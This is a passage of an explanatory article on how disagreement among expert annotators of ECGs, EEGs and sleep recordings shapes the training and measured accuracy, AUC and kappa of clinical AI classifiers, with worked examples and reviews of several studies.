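# How disagreement between expert annotators affects the measured performance of clinical AI classifiers

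## How is a clinical AI classifier trained and scored against expert labels?

A clinical AI classifier is a program that sorts medical recordings or images into classes, such as normal and abnormal. Developers have built classifiers for heart traces, brain waves, X-rays and tissue slides. Many learn from examples that clinical experts labelled by eye, and the developers then test them on other examples labelled the same way. These experts, called annotators, often disagree about the same recording. A published accuracy figure therefore depends on both how well the program works and whose labels the developers counted as correct, and readers cannot separate the two from the figure alone.

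Cardiac mapping is a good example. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart beat in a fast and disorganised way. One treatment is ablation, in which a cardiologist threads a catheter into the heart and destroys small areas of tissue. The standard procedure electrically isolates the pulmonary veins, but this alone brings long-term success in only about half of patients with persistent fibrillation, according to *Artificial intelligence for individualized treatment of persistent atrial fibrillation* (Deisenhofer, Albenque and colleagues, 2025). Cardiologists have therefore looked for further targets in the heart's electrical signals. One candidate is spatiotemporal dispersion, a pattern in which neighbouring electrodes record activation one after another over much or all of a fibrillation cycle.

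### From the catheter to a test result

The training data come from electrograms, which are electrical signals that electrodes inside the heart record. A mapping catheter carries several electrodes, so it records several neighbouring electrograms at once. Cardiologists find dispersion in these recordings by eye, according to *Identification of Spatiotemporal Dispersion Electrograms in Atrial Fibrillation Ablation Using Machine Learning*. To make training data, an annotator labels one segment of signal at a time as positive if it shows dispersion and negative if not. Deisenhofer and colleagues give a fairly strict rule for dispersion, which requires three or more adjacent electrograms whose activation spans the entire cycle. The annotator still has to judge where activation begins in a noisy trace.

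Developers collect many labelled segments and keep some of them apart as a test set. The rest form the training set. For each training segment the model produces a score *p* between 0 and 1, and the training procedure compares it with the label *y*, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. A common measure of the mismatch is the log loss:

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

If the label is positive and the model's score is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the score is 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers over many passes through the data to reduce the average loss. Because the *y* in this formula is the annotator's label rather than the tissue's actual condition, a mislabelled segment counts as much as any other. A model trained on one radiologist's labels may simply learn to repeat that radiologist's opinion, a possibility that *The problem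 with the ‘truth’* raises about endometriosis scans.

Deisenhofer and colleagues ran a clinical trial of AF-Xplorer, a program that went through these steps on a large scale. The French company Volta Medical trained it on 275,020 annotated electrograms. It combines a neural network with a model that uses features extracted from the signal in a separate step. Together they give a probability of dispersion in less than a tenth of a second, while the catheter is still in the heart. The test data included 113,920 electrograms with one expert's label each and 14,490 that five cardiac electrophysiologists labelled without seeing one another's answers.

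A model's score becomes a positive or negative prediction only when someone sets a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a segment that scores 0.72 is classified as positive. If the test label is also positive, the evaluator counts the prediction as correct. If a stricter annotator had labelled the segment negative, the same prediction would count as a false positive.

Choosing the threshold is a medical question, and Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that the choice should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Their example is a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who operate extensively whenever that probability is above 10% accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each malignant tumour they treat this way.

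### "Reference standard" and "ground truth"

Machine-learning engineers usually call the labels in a test set the "ground truth", while researchers who study diagnostic tests use the term "reference standard". According to *Simplified Artificial Intelligence Terminology for Pathologists*, people in pathology assume that ground truth data is correct even when it rests on the opinion of experienced clinicians. "Reference standard" is the better term because it does not imply that the labels are correct, and it refers to a procedure, so readers can ask how often that procedure is wrong.

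Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, define a reference standard in the usual way, as the best available method for finding out whether a condition is present. They note that what counts as best depends on "opinion and practice within the medical, laboratory, and regulatory community". A widely agreed gold standard qualifies, and where none exists, so does a proxy that correlates highly with the clinical outcome. Developers may also compare a model with a weaker method, but Chen and colleagues hold that they should then claim only agreement with that method, not accuracy, sensitivity or specificity.

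The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had recommended much the same for diagnostic tests in general in its non-binding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). Under the guidance, a manufacturer without a reference standard does the same calculations but reports "positive percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and "negative percent agreement" instead of specificity. A panel of experts may construct a reference standard where none exists, provided that it works independently of the new test's results and that the product's label describes what the panel did.

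One cardiologist's reading of an electrogram doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because it may well be the best available method for finding dispersion, yet a second cardiologist might not accept it. It is therefore useful to define "reference standard" broadly, as whatever procedure an evaluator treats as correct when scoring a model, however good or bad that procedure is. The metrics can then keep their familiar names, as long as the reader remembers that "correct" in their definitions means "the same as the reference standard".

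### The metrics

In an example test set of 1,000 segments, 200 are positive according to the reference standard. A model with a fixed threshold classifies 240 of the 1,000 as positive. Each segment is then a true positive, false positive, false negative or true negative.

| | Reference standard positive | Reference standard negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model positive** | 160 (true positives) | 80 (false positives) | 240 |
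| **Model negative** | 40 (false negatives) | 720 (true negatives) | 760 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are positive, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model labels positive, 160 of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of negative cases that the model labels negative, 720 of 800, or 90%. Accuracy is the share of all cases in which the model's label matches the reference standard, 880 of 1,000, or 88%.

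A cardiologist using the model during a catheter procedure sees its answer but not the reference label, and needs to know how far to trust that answer. The positive predictive value is the share of the model's positive calls that the reference standard confirms, 160 of 240, or 67%. The negative predictive value is the share of its negative calls that the reference standard confirms, 720 of 760, or 95%. Both values change with prevalence. If only 50 of the 1,000 segments were positive, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the model would correctly call 40 segments positive and wrongly call 95 positive, so its positive predictive value would drop to 30%.

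Accuracy is misleading when one class is much more common than the other. A model that labels every segment negative gets all 800 negative segments right, so its accuracy is 80%, only eight points below that of the working model in the table, but its sensitivity is zero. Van Calster and colleagues point out that the more lopsided the classes are, the easier it is to reach a high accuracy this way.

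The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a model's performance at every possible threshold, so an evaluator does not have to choose one. It plots sensitivity against one minus specificity, which is the false-alarm rate. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the model classifies no cases as positive, to the top right, where the threshold is so low that it classifies every case as positive. The model in the table has 80% sensitivity at a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives one point on its curve.

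The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with a tie counting as half. The test set above contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs, and a model that ranks all of them correctly has an AUC of 1. The always-no model was 80% accurate, but it gives every segment the same score. Every pair is therefore a tie, and its AUC is 0.5, the value for a model that cannot tell the classes apart.

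Changing a model's scores doesn't affect its AUC if their order stays the same. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing all the ovarian tumour model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for extensive surgery. A good AUC therefore reveals little about how a model performs at the threshold its users have chosen. The AUC also depends on the labels as much as accuracy does. Deisenhofer and colleagues report an AUC of 0.94 on their single-annotated test set, which means that when an electrogram the annotator had called dispersed was paired with one the annotator had not, the software gave the dispersed one the higher score 94% of the time. Wrong labels can shift any of these metrics, sometimes upwards.

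### Agreement between annotators

The same kind of table can compare two annotators. Suppose two experts label the 1,000 segments, each calls 200 of them positive, and they give the same label to 900, for a raw agreement of 0.90. They then agree on 150 positives and 750 negatives, and each expert labels 50 segments positive that the other labels negative.

Some of that agreement would occur even if neither looked at the signals. Two people who each said "positive" at random one time in five would both say it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases, and both say "negative" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68. Cohen's kappa expresses how much of the remaining distance the experts cover:

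κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreement. The two experts differ on 100 segments, where chance would have them differ on 320. They therefore have 31% of the disagreement that chance would produce, and kappa is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69.

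Studies with more than two annotators usually average agreement over all pairs. The common measure is Fleiss' kappa, which computes chance agreement from one shared rate of positive calls, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own rate. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians each read 20 fetal heart traces. Four of them call between six and nine traces abnormal, and the fifth calls twelve. On average, a pair agrees on 73% of the traces, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.44. Without the fifth obstetrician, agreement rises to 88% and kappa to 0.74. One annotator who reads differently can therefore lower the average, and checking the individual pairs can reveal this. The estimate is also very imprecise with only 20 traces, and the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.44 is 0.20 to 0.67.

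Kappa depends on prevalence as well as on the annotators. If two experts each label 90% of truly positive and 90% of truly negative segments correctly, and their errors are independent once the true class is known, they agree on 82% of segments at any prevalence. Their kappa is 0.64 when half the segments are positive, but it falls to 0.53 at a prevalence of 20% and 0.25 at 5%, even though the experts are just as accurate. As positives become rare, both experts label most segments negative, so the agreement expected by chance rises. The same number of disagreements is then a larger share of the number expected by chance, which lowers kappa.

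Statisticians often call this a paradox, and some take it as a reason to distrust kappa. Vanbelle and colleagues are less concerned because they read kappa as a measure of reliability, the ability of a test to distinguish between patients in a given population. When nearly all patients are alike, the same amount of error obscures more of the differences between them. On that reading, a low kappa is accurate, but it describes the annotators and the population together, so a kappa from a data set with few positives is not comparable with one from a balanced set. Reporting agreement on each class also helps. In the first example, the two experts' positive calls match 75% of the time and their negative calls 94%.

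### Agreement and correctness

Two cardiologists and a model may all agree that a segment is dispersed, but their agreement doesn't establish whether the tissue under the catheter helps sustain the fibrillation, which is what matters to the patient. Experts who trained together can share a mistaken habit, and a model trained on their labels will probably learn it and score well for repeating it.

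The FDA guidance includes a worked example, with invented numbers, that shows all three comparisons. A new test and an older, imperfect test are both applied to 220 people whose real condition is known from a reference standard. The two tests agree on 211 people, or 96%, but both are wrong about seven of them, which comparing the two tests could not reveal. They disagree on the other nine people. The new test is right about eight of these, but anyone who scored it against the old test would count all nine as its errors. Measured against the old test, the new test has a positive percent agreement of 91% and a negative percent agreement of 97%. Its real sensitivity is 86% and its real specificity is 99%. Scoring it against the old test therefore overstates its sensitivity and understates its specificity, which can be known only from the reference standard. Cardiologists have no such independent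 check when they label dispersion. They can ask more experts, or wait to see how the patient does after ablation.

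## How much do experts disagree about medical signals, and what do models learn from it?

Researchers have measured how much experts disagree when reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity from the skin; electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record brain activity from the scalp; and overnight sleep recordings. In these studies, kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, ranges from below 0.1 to above 0.9. Much of that variation comes from differences in the patients, the classes and the experts' preparation.

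### Electrocardiograms

In *Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care*, a study from August 2026, six annotators labelled the heart rhythms in 592 ECG segments from 226 intensive-care patients at Amsterdam UMC, a university hospital. The final label was sinus rhythm (the normal heartbeat) for 62% of segments, atrial fibrillation for 20% and some other rhythm for 18%. The median kappa between two annotators was 0.60 for sinus rhythm and 0.49 for atrial fibrillation. A senior annotator also read the segments on which the others had disagreed. The median kappa between the senior annotator and the others was 0.35, and a lower value is expected because this comparison excluded the easy segments.

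Cardiologists can agree about atrial fibrillation much more than this. *R-R Interval Histogram-Based Deep Learning for 3-Class Atrial Fibrillation Screening* (2026) reports that a second cardiologist reviewed 150 segments from a garment that records the heartbeat and matched the original labels on 96.7% of them, for a kappa of 0.95. But the segments were split equally between noise, fibrillation and no fibrillation. Equal class sizes favour a high kappa, and noise is fairly easy to recognise. Intensive-care recordings are probably also harder to read.

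Agreement also looks better when researchers compare annotators with a consensus that the same annotators helped to form. *VitalDB Arrhythmia Database* (2026), which covers ECGs from 482 surgical cases, reports a kappa of 0.930 between the first and final labels. Only 45 of the cases needed a decision by the full committee, so most of the others presumably kept their first labels. Agreement was lowest for supraventricular beats, where annotators have to spot faint activity in the heart's upper chambers.

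Physicians often disagree about subtle changes in the shape of an ECG trace. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children* (2025), three physicians gave the same initial interpretation for 222 of 310 ECGs, or about 71%. In 34 of the other 88, at least one physician missed an abnormality in the ST segment or T wave, the part of the trace that shows the heart muscle recovering after each beat. Agreement was lower in *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026), where doctors looked for signs of a blocked coronary artery. Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 among five emergency specialists and 0.09 among five residents, who were still in specialist training. The confidence interval for the residents included zero.

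### Electroencephalograms

The largest of the EEG studies is *Interrater Reliability of Expert Electroencephalographers Identifying Seizures and Rhythmic and Periodic Patterns* (Jing, Ge and colleagues, 2023). In it, 30 experts from 18 institutions scored 50,697 ten-second segments from 2,711 EEGs, though each expert scored only some of the segments. They labeled each segment as seizure, one of four patterns that can accompany brain injury or seizures, or "other". The four patterns are lateralized (mainly on one side of the brain) and generalized (on both sides) forms of periodic discharges and rhythmic delta activity. Periodic discharges are sharp waves that recur at fairly regular intervals, and rhythmic delta activity is a run of slow, regular waves.

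Pairs of experts chose the same class for 52% of segments on average, with a kappa of 0.42. The average expert matched the group's consensus 65% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. Quoting the consensus figures can make the same experts look considerably more reliable.

The experts find some of the six classes harder than others. *An Automated Classifier of Harmful Brain Activities for Clinical Usage* (2025) compares individual votes with the consensus in a data set of 1,063 patients, in which at least ten experts labelled each segment. When the consensus was "other", 78% of the votes agreed with it. Agreement was about 70% for both kinds of periodic discharge and 61% for seizures, but only 57% for generalized and 54% for lateralized rhythmic delta activity. Only 37% of the votes for the lateralized delta pattern were on segments where it was the consensus.

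In a second data set, with seven or fewer experts per segment, the votes matched the consensus 77% to 91% of the time, depending on the class. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because when only two or three experts vote, each vote strongly influences the consensus it is compared with, and when only one votes, that vote always matches the consensus.

Case mix can affect measured agreement even more. Beuchat, Alloussi and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective evaluation of interrater agreement between EEG technologists and neurophysiologists*, found 97% agreement on seizures and status epilepticus (a prolonged seizure, or several in close succession) across 1,528 recordings of 20 minutes each. Most recordings of that length contain neither, and readers easily agree when both are absent. Jing and colleagues instead asked their experts to choose among six classes, several of which look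 alike.

### Sleep stages

Sleep technologists divide a night's recording into 30-second epochs and label each one as wakefulness, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep or one of three non-REM stages, from N1 (the lightest) to N3 (the deepest). The technologists follow a manual from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, so sleep staging shows how much disagreement remains when everyone has the same written rules.

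In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023), ten scorers from seven sleep centres in Europe and Australia each scored the same 50 nights. Fleiss' kappa was 0.71 overall, and for single stages it ranged from 0.86 for REM sleep to 0.41 for N1. All ten scorers agreed on 48% of epochs, but they unanimously scored only 141 epochs as N1, about 4% of those that the majority scored as N1. One scorer found 3,023 minutes of N1 in the 50 nights and another found 987.

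Other studies also found low agreement on N1. According to *Personalized Scorer Modeling* (2026), five scorers were unanimous on about 12% of N1 epochs in each of two data sets, compared with well over half of all epochs. The review *Polysomnography in Transition* (2025) cites a meta-analysis of 11 studies that found a kappa of 0.76 overall and 0.24 for N1.

N1 is usually short and lies between other stages, so much of it falls in epochs that begin as one stage and end as another. The manual still requires a single label for each of these epochs. Nikkonen and colleagues found lower agreement in patients who changed stage more often, but they didn't think transitions explained all of the disagreement. Some people also lack the alpha waves whose disappearance helps scorers recognise the onset of sleep.

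### Why experts disagree

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) divide the uncertainty behind a label into two parts. Annotation uncertainty comes from the annotators and the labelling process, and developers can reduce it by recruiting more annotators, training them better or improving the labelling tool. Inherent uncertainty comes from the limits of the recording, and these measures generally can't remove it. Both appear as disagreement between annotators, so it is hard to tell from the labels alone how much of each there is.

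Missing information is the clearest source of inherent uncertainty. A cardiologist normally knows a patient's symptoms, and an epileptologist what happened before the EEG, but annotators often receive only a short signal segment. In *Acute Coronary Syndrome Risk Prediction Using Portable Cable-Free ECG Device* (2026), physicians judged whether patients had an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on much the same scale as kappa, was 0.38 for a panel that had only the ECG and 0.51 for a separate panel that also had symptoms and risk factors. Some of the difference may come from the panels having different members.

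*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) examines a different task, in which 186 physicians judged whether chatbot answers to medical questions met set criteria. When a question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for questions without such problems. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds hardly changed. This suggests that some disagreement that seems inherent would disappear if annotators received a longer recording or the patient's history, though the effect accounts for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Extra information also complicates model testing, because if annotators know the history and the model has only the signal, the labels may depend on facts unavailable to the model.

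Vague rules leave annotators to draw the boundary themselves. The Salzburg criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus, a prolonged seizure without convulsions, are more explicit than most, but two raters who applied them to 469 EEGs disagreed on 107 (kappa 0.55), according to *Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus* (2024). A third of the disagreements came from the criterion for rhythmic slow activity, typically because one rater saw a fluctuating rhythm and the other saw slow waves with no regular form. Hypsarrhythmia, the chaotic EEG pattern of a severe infant epilepsy, is worse defined. Cramer, Johnsen and colleagues (2026) write in *Inter‐rater reliability and clinical utility of the BASED score* that its main features lack clear definitions and its reliability is poor, so they tested a scoring system with defined criteria as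 an alternative.

A shared manual helps only if people interpret it the same way. In Nikkonen and colleagues' study, the three pairs of scorers who worked at the same centre had the highest pairwise kappas, between 0.78 and 0.85. The lowest, 0.58, was between two scorers from different centres. Joint training may bring large gains. In *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring*, Choi, Ha and colleagues (2026) had three scorers with at least ten years' experience review the manual together before they scored 30 nights independently. Their kappa was 0.93 overall and 0.87 for N1, though the overall figure fell to 0.86 in patients with severe sleep apnoea, whose sleep is more broken. The study had only three scorers and no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show how much of the agreement came from the training, but it does show that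 kappa for sleep recordings isn't fixed near 0.7.

Experts who understand the rules in the same way may still require different amounts of evidence before they call a case positive. Jing and colleagues tested whether this could explain the disagreement in their EEG study. Experts who differed only in strictness would fall at different points on one ROC curve, while experts who were better at recognising a pattern would catch more true cases at the same rate of false alarms and so fall on a different curve. A single curve explained a median of 95% of the variation in the experts' true-positive and false-positive rates, and a median of 75% of the variation in their precision and sensitivity. Jing and colleagues conclude that the experts differed mostly in their thresholds rather than their expertise.

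*Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of expert disagreement. Five to seven specialists reviewed each of 604 EEGs from a portable system made by Ceribell, which employs several of the study's authors. A majority found status epilepticus in eight recordings. One reviewer identified only one of the eight and called no others positive. Another identified all eight but also called about 80 others positive. When the researchers took the majority of three reviewers, the number of positive recordings ranged from 4 to 18, depending on which three they chose.

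Thresholds don't matter this much in every task. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute only 2.4% of the variation in the physicians' labels of chatbot answers to consistent differences in leniency. Another 16% came from the criteria, and the rest depended on the case or remained unexplained. An annotator's leniency can be corrected for if it is consistent across cases, but no single adjustment would correct disagreements of this kind.

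Some disagreement comes from lapses. In the study of schoolchildren's ECGs, at least one physician failed to record a third-degree atrioventricular block in three cases. This block is a complete loss of conduction between the upper and lower chambers and is usually distinctive, so a slip is a plausible explanation. Repeat readings detect lapses more directly. In the study of the ECG garment, the original annotator reread the same 150 segments that the second cardiologist reviewed. The new labels matched the old ones on 94% (kappa 0.91), so about nine segments changed class. The second cardiologist differed from the original labels on only about five. The gap could easily be chance, but the rereading shows that experts would still disagree somewhat even if they all used the same rules and thresholds, because individual experts don't fully agree with themselves.

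There is little evidence on how time pressure affects agreement. In *Automated Long-Term EEG Review*, four reviewers each read 76 six-hour EEG recordings. The fastest took an average of 2.5 minutes per recording and had the best agreement with the reference standard, 0.72 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic similar to kappa but less dependent on prevalence. The next fastest took 2.8 minutes and had the worst agreement, 0.45. The slowest took 4.0 minutes and reached 0.68. The reviewers differed in more than speed, so these results don't show that reading quickly is harmless. A proper test would have the same people read under different time limits. Nikkonen and colleagues looked for fatigue by checking whether agreement fell from the beginning of a night's recording to the end, and found no sign of it. More time should reduce slips, but there is little reason to expect it to reduce disagreement between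 annotators who use different rules or thresholds.

Adding annotators makes the combined label steadier, since random slips and differences in strictness partly cancel out, but it doesn't make any two experts agree more often. It also can't supply information missing from the recording or correct a habit that the whole group shares. Better rules and joint training can reduce differences in interpretation and probably some differences in threshold. Merging classes can also raise agreement. When Nikkonen and colleagues combined N1 and N2 into one "light sleep" stage, the average agreement between two scorers rose from 79% to 84%. Part of that rise is automatic, because there were fewer classes to disagree about, and the merged labels can't be used to measure the amount of N1.

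### Random errors and consistent habits in training

The effect of wrong labels on a model depends heavily on whether the errors follow a pattern. Suppose 1,000 truly dispersed electrograms give the model nearly identical inputs, and an annotator mislabels a random 10% of them. The training data then contain 900 positive and 100 negative labels for nearly the same input. Average log loss is lowest when the model's score equals the share of positive labels, so training moves the score towards 0.9. If the annotator makes errors at the same rate on 1,000 non-dispersed electrograms, training moves the score for those towards 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the model classifies all 2,000 correctly, although the annotator mislabeled 200 of them.

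More generally, let *q* be the true share of positives among cases that look alike to the model, and let *e* be the rate at which an annotator randomly switches labels in either direction. The share of positive labels, and therefore the score that training aims for, is

score = *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*q*

Random errors pull all scores towards 0.5, but as long as *e* is below 0.5, a higher *q* still gives a higher score, and any *q* above 0.5 still gives a score above 0.5.

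A model can average out random label errors only if it has enough similar examples. If 30% of labels are wrong at random and the training data contain 11 similar cases, there is about an 8% chance that most of the 11 labels are wrong. With 101 similar cases, that chance is negligible. Large neural networks can also memorise individual wrong labels instead of averaging over them. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments which found that label errors lower a model's accuracy, make the model more complicated than necessary, increase the number of training examples it requires and make useful features harder to identify.

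Collecting more labels from the same annotator does not, however, correct a consistent habit. Suppose an annotator accepts dispersion only when activation spans the whole fibrillation cycle, and so rejects every electrogram in which it spans 80%, while a colleague with a looser definition would accept them. All these signals are labelled negative in the first annotator's training data, so training moves the model's score for them towards zero. Ten times as many labels would only bring the score closer to zero, because there are no opposite errors to cancel the habit.

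Strictness can fall between these two cases. If a cautious annotator misses 60% of positives at random and never raises a false alarm, a model trained on those labels will score clear positives near 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would call them all negative, but it would still rank them above the negatives, so a lower threshold would recover them. Real annotators are more likely to miss faint positives than clear ones. The model then has few or no labels that show how a faint positive differs from a negative, and lowering the threshold will help much less.

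Developers can turn some annotators' habits into something closer to random error by dividing the recordings randomly among several annotators. A strict annotator's negatives then partly offset a lenient one's positives, and the model learns something like their average threshold. This fails if each annotator labels a different hospital's patients, because the model may then learn a different threshold for each hospital.

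### Eleven consultants and eleven models

Sylolypavan and colleagues tested what happens when developers train otherwise identical models on different experts' labels. Eleven intensive-care consultants (senior specialists) at the Queen Elizabeth University Hospital in Glasgow each labelled the same 60 hourly patient records, drawn at random from 80,291. Each record contained six values that the consultants use routinely: heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen, the oxygen concentration in the patient's air supply, and the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, two drugs that support the circulation. The consultants graded each record from A, for a relatively stable patient, to E, for severe cardiovascular instability. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.38.

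Sylolypavan and colleagues then trained a separate random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on each consultant's 60 labels. Three other methods gave comparable results. To measure how well a model could reproduce its consultant's grading, they repeatedly trained it on four-fifths of the labels and tested it on the rest. The scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect. The researchers call this score the "learnability" of the labels and take a low value as a sign that the consultant applied less consistent or more complicated rules.

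For outside data they used HiRID, a public database of intensive-care patients in Bern, Switzerland. All 11 models graded the same 2,600 records, half from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive and half from the last hour before a patient died there. The average kappa between two models was 0.26, and individual pairs ranged from −0.01, no better than chance, to 0.48. The models agreed less about the patients who left alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.17) than about those who died (0.27). So if a hospital had installed one of these models, a patient's grade would have depended heavily on which consultant had labelled the training data.

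Two of the consultants, code-named C2 and C8, show how a model learns an annotator's labelling habit. Both consultants' labels were highly learnable, so inconsistency does not obviously explain the difference between the two.

| | C2 | C8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Middle grade (C), consultant's labels** | 3.3% | 36.7% |
| **Middle grade (C), model's predictions in Bern** | 1.4% | 12.5% |
| **Worst grade (E), consultant's labels** | 10.0% | 1.7% |
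| **Worst grade (E), model's predictions in Bern** | 11.2% | 1.5% |

C8 used the middle grade freely and almost never gave the worst one, while C2 did roughly the opposite, and each consultant's model showed the same pattern when it graded new patients in another country. The kappa between the two models was 0.27. Sylolypavan and colleagues suggest that such differences may reflect valid clinical judgments, in which case removing them as noise would lose information. The models were also trained on very little data. C8 gave the worst grade to 1.7% of 60 records, which is a single patient, so C8's model had only one example of that grade to learn from.

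The researchers then tested the usual remedy, a majority vote. A model trained on the majority label of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on the Bern data. When they took the vote only among consultants whose labels had a learnability above 0.7, the model scored 0.438, better than nearly all the individual models. They recommend that developers check how learnable each expert's labels are before combining them, and leave out experts whose labels fall below a set level.

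This experiment is not enough to support that recommendation. The researchers counted only an A as correct for patients who were discharged and only an E for patients who died. Because each record gets one grade, the score is the share of records a model got right, and a model that answered A every time would have scored 0.5. Both consensus models scored lower. A model could therefore raise its score a good deal just by giving more As and Es. The two models that predicted the most discharges correctly were trained on labels from C2 and C4, two of the consultants with highly learnable labels. The selective vote may have won because it favoured consultants who were willing to give an A, and not because their judgment was more consistent. Learnability is also an imperfect test of quality, since an expert who followed a simple but wrong rule would score very well on it.

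A second experiment used five hourly readings for each of 1,064 Bern patients, because consultants normally look at trends. The models did better when the researchers averaged the grades over the five hours and counted milder averages as predictions of discharge or death. Under that scoring, Fleiss' kappa rose to 0.58 for the patients who died and was 0.29 for those who left alive. The selective vote still beat the full majority vote, but only slightly. Its advantage was much larger under a stricter rule that accepted only averages at or near the ends of the scale. This fits the suspicion that a good part of the advantage came from how the researchers converted grades into predictions.

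Sylolypavan and colleagues also doubt that developers can solve the problem by finding one "super expert" and using only that person's labels. They didn't know which consultants were the most senior, so they checked whether the models that best reproduced their own consultant's labels also did best in Bern. The correlation was 0.51 in the first experiment, and in the second it was 0.64 under the strict rule and −0.51 under the milder one. These correlations are weak evidence about seniority, because a senior doctor's labels aren't necessarily the easiest to learn.

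The researchers acknowledge most of these limits. Most of the models performed poorly, and the researchers give the small and unbalanced training set, the choice of six values and differences between the two hospitals as possible reasons. They had no outcomes for the Glasgow patients, so they could not check which consultant's grades were closest to the truth. They also did not ask anyone to label the same record twice. With so few records, random labeling errors would not have averaged out, and the study can't separate their effect on the models from that of lasting differences in judgment. The C2 and C8 figures suggest that lasting differences account for at least part of the effect.

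The researchers called for a larger study with more consultants, more balanced grades and repeated records, but no one appears to have replicated the work. Later papers mostly cite the original result. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*, a 2026 review, uses it as evidence that experts' "systematic noise" affects the reliability of AI decisions, but adds no new data. The finding that different experts' labels produce different models is consistent with the mathematics of training and the EEG evidence on thresholds, but the advice to drop experts whose labels are less learnable is still based on 11 doctors and 60 records.

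## What does label error do to accuracy and AUC?

Label errors in a test set can raise or lower a model's measured score. The direction and size of the change depend on whether the model and the annotator tend to be wrong about the same cases. To calculate the change, we have to assume that each segment has a true class, because otherwise no label could be wrong. That assumption is open to dispute when experts can't agree on what dispersion is. The simplest calculation also assumes independent errors, meaning that among cases of the same true class, the model is equally likely to be wrong whether the label is right or wrong.

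### Accuracy

Suppose a model is right about a share *m* of cases and the labels are right about a share *a*, and that both rates are the same for positives and negatives. The model's prediction matches the label when both are right, which happens in *ma* of cases. It also matches when both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Therefore

measured accuracy = *ma* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *a*)

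A model that is 95% accurate will appear 86% accurate when scored on labels that are 90% accurate (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86). In 1,000 cases, the evaluator would count 140 mistakes, but in 95 of them, about two-thirds, the model is right and the label is wrong.

The formula can also be written as

measured accuracy = 0.5 + (2*a* − 1)(*m* − 0.5)

When labels are 90% accurate, 2*a* − 1 is 0.8, so a model's measured margin over 50% accuracy is 80% of its true margin. Differences between models shrink by the same factor. Two models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% have measured accuracies of 86% and 82%, so an evaluator needs more test cases to tell them apart.

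### Sensitivity, specificity and rare classes

Annotators rarely miss positives and mislabel negatives at the same rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 segments are truly positive, and an annotator has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The annotator correctly labels 170 of the positives and misses 30. Of the 800 negatives, the annotator correctly labels 760 and calls 40 positive.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
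|---|---|---|---|
| **Labelled positive** | 170 | 40 | 210 |
| **Labelled negative** | 30 | 760 | 790 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Labels have predictive values, just as a model's predictions do. Here the labels' positive predictive value (PPV) is 170 of 210, or 81.0%, and their negative predictive value (NPV) is 760 of 790, or 96.2%. A perfect model would call only the 200 truly positive cases positive, so it would match 170 of the 210 positive labels and 760 of the 790 negative labels. Its measured sensitivity would therefore equal the labels' PPV, and its measured specificity would equal their NPV.

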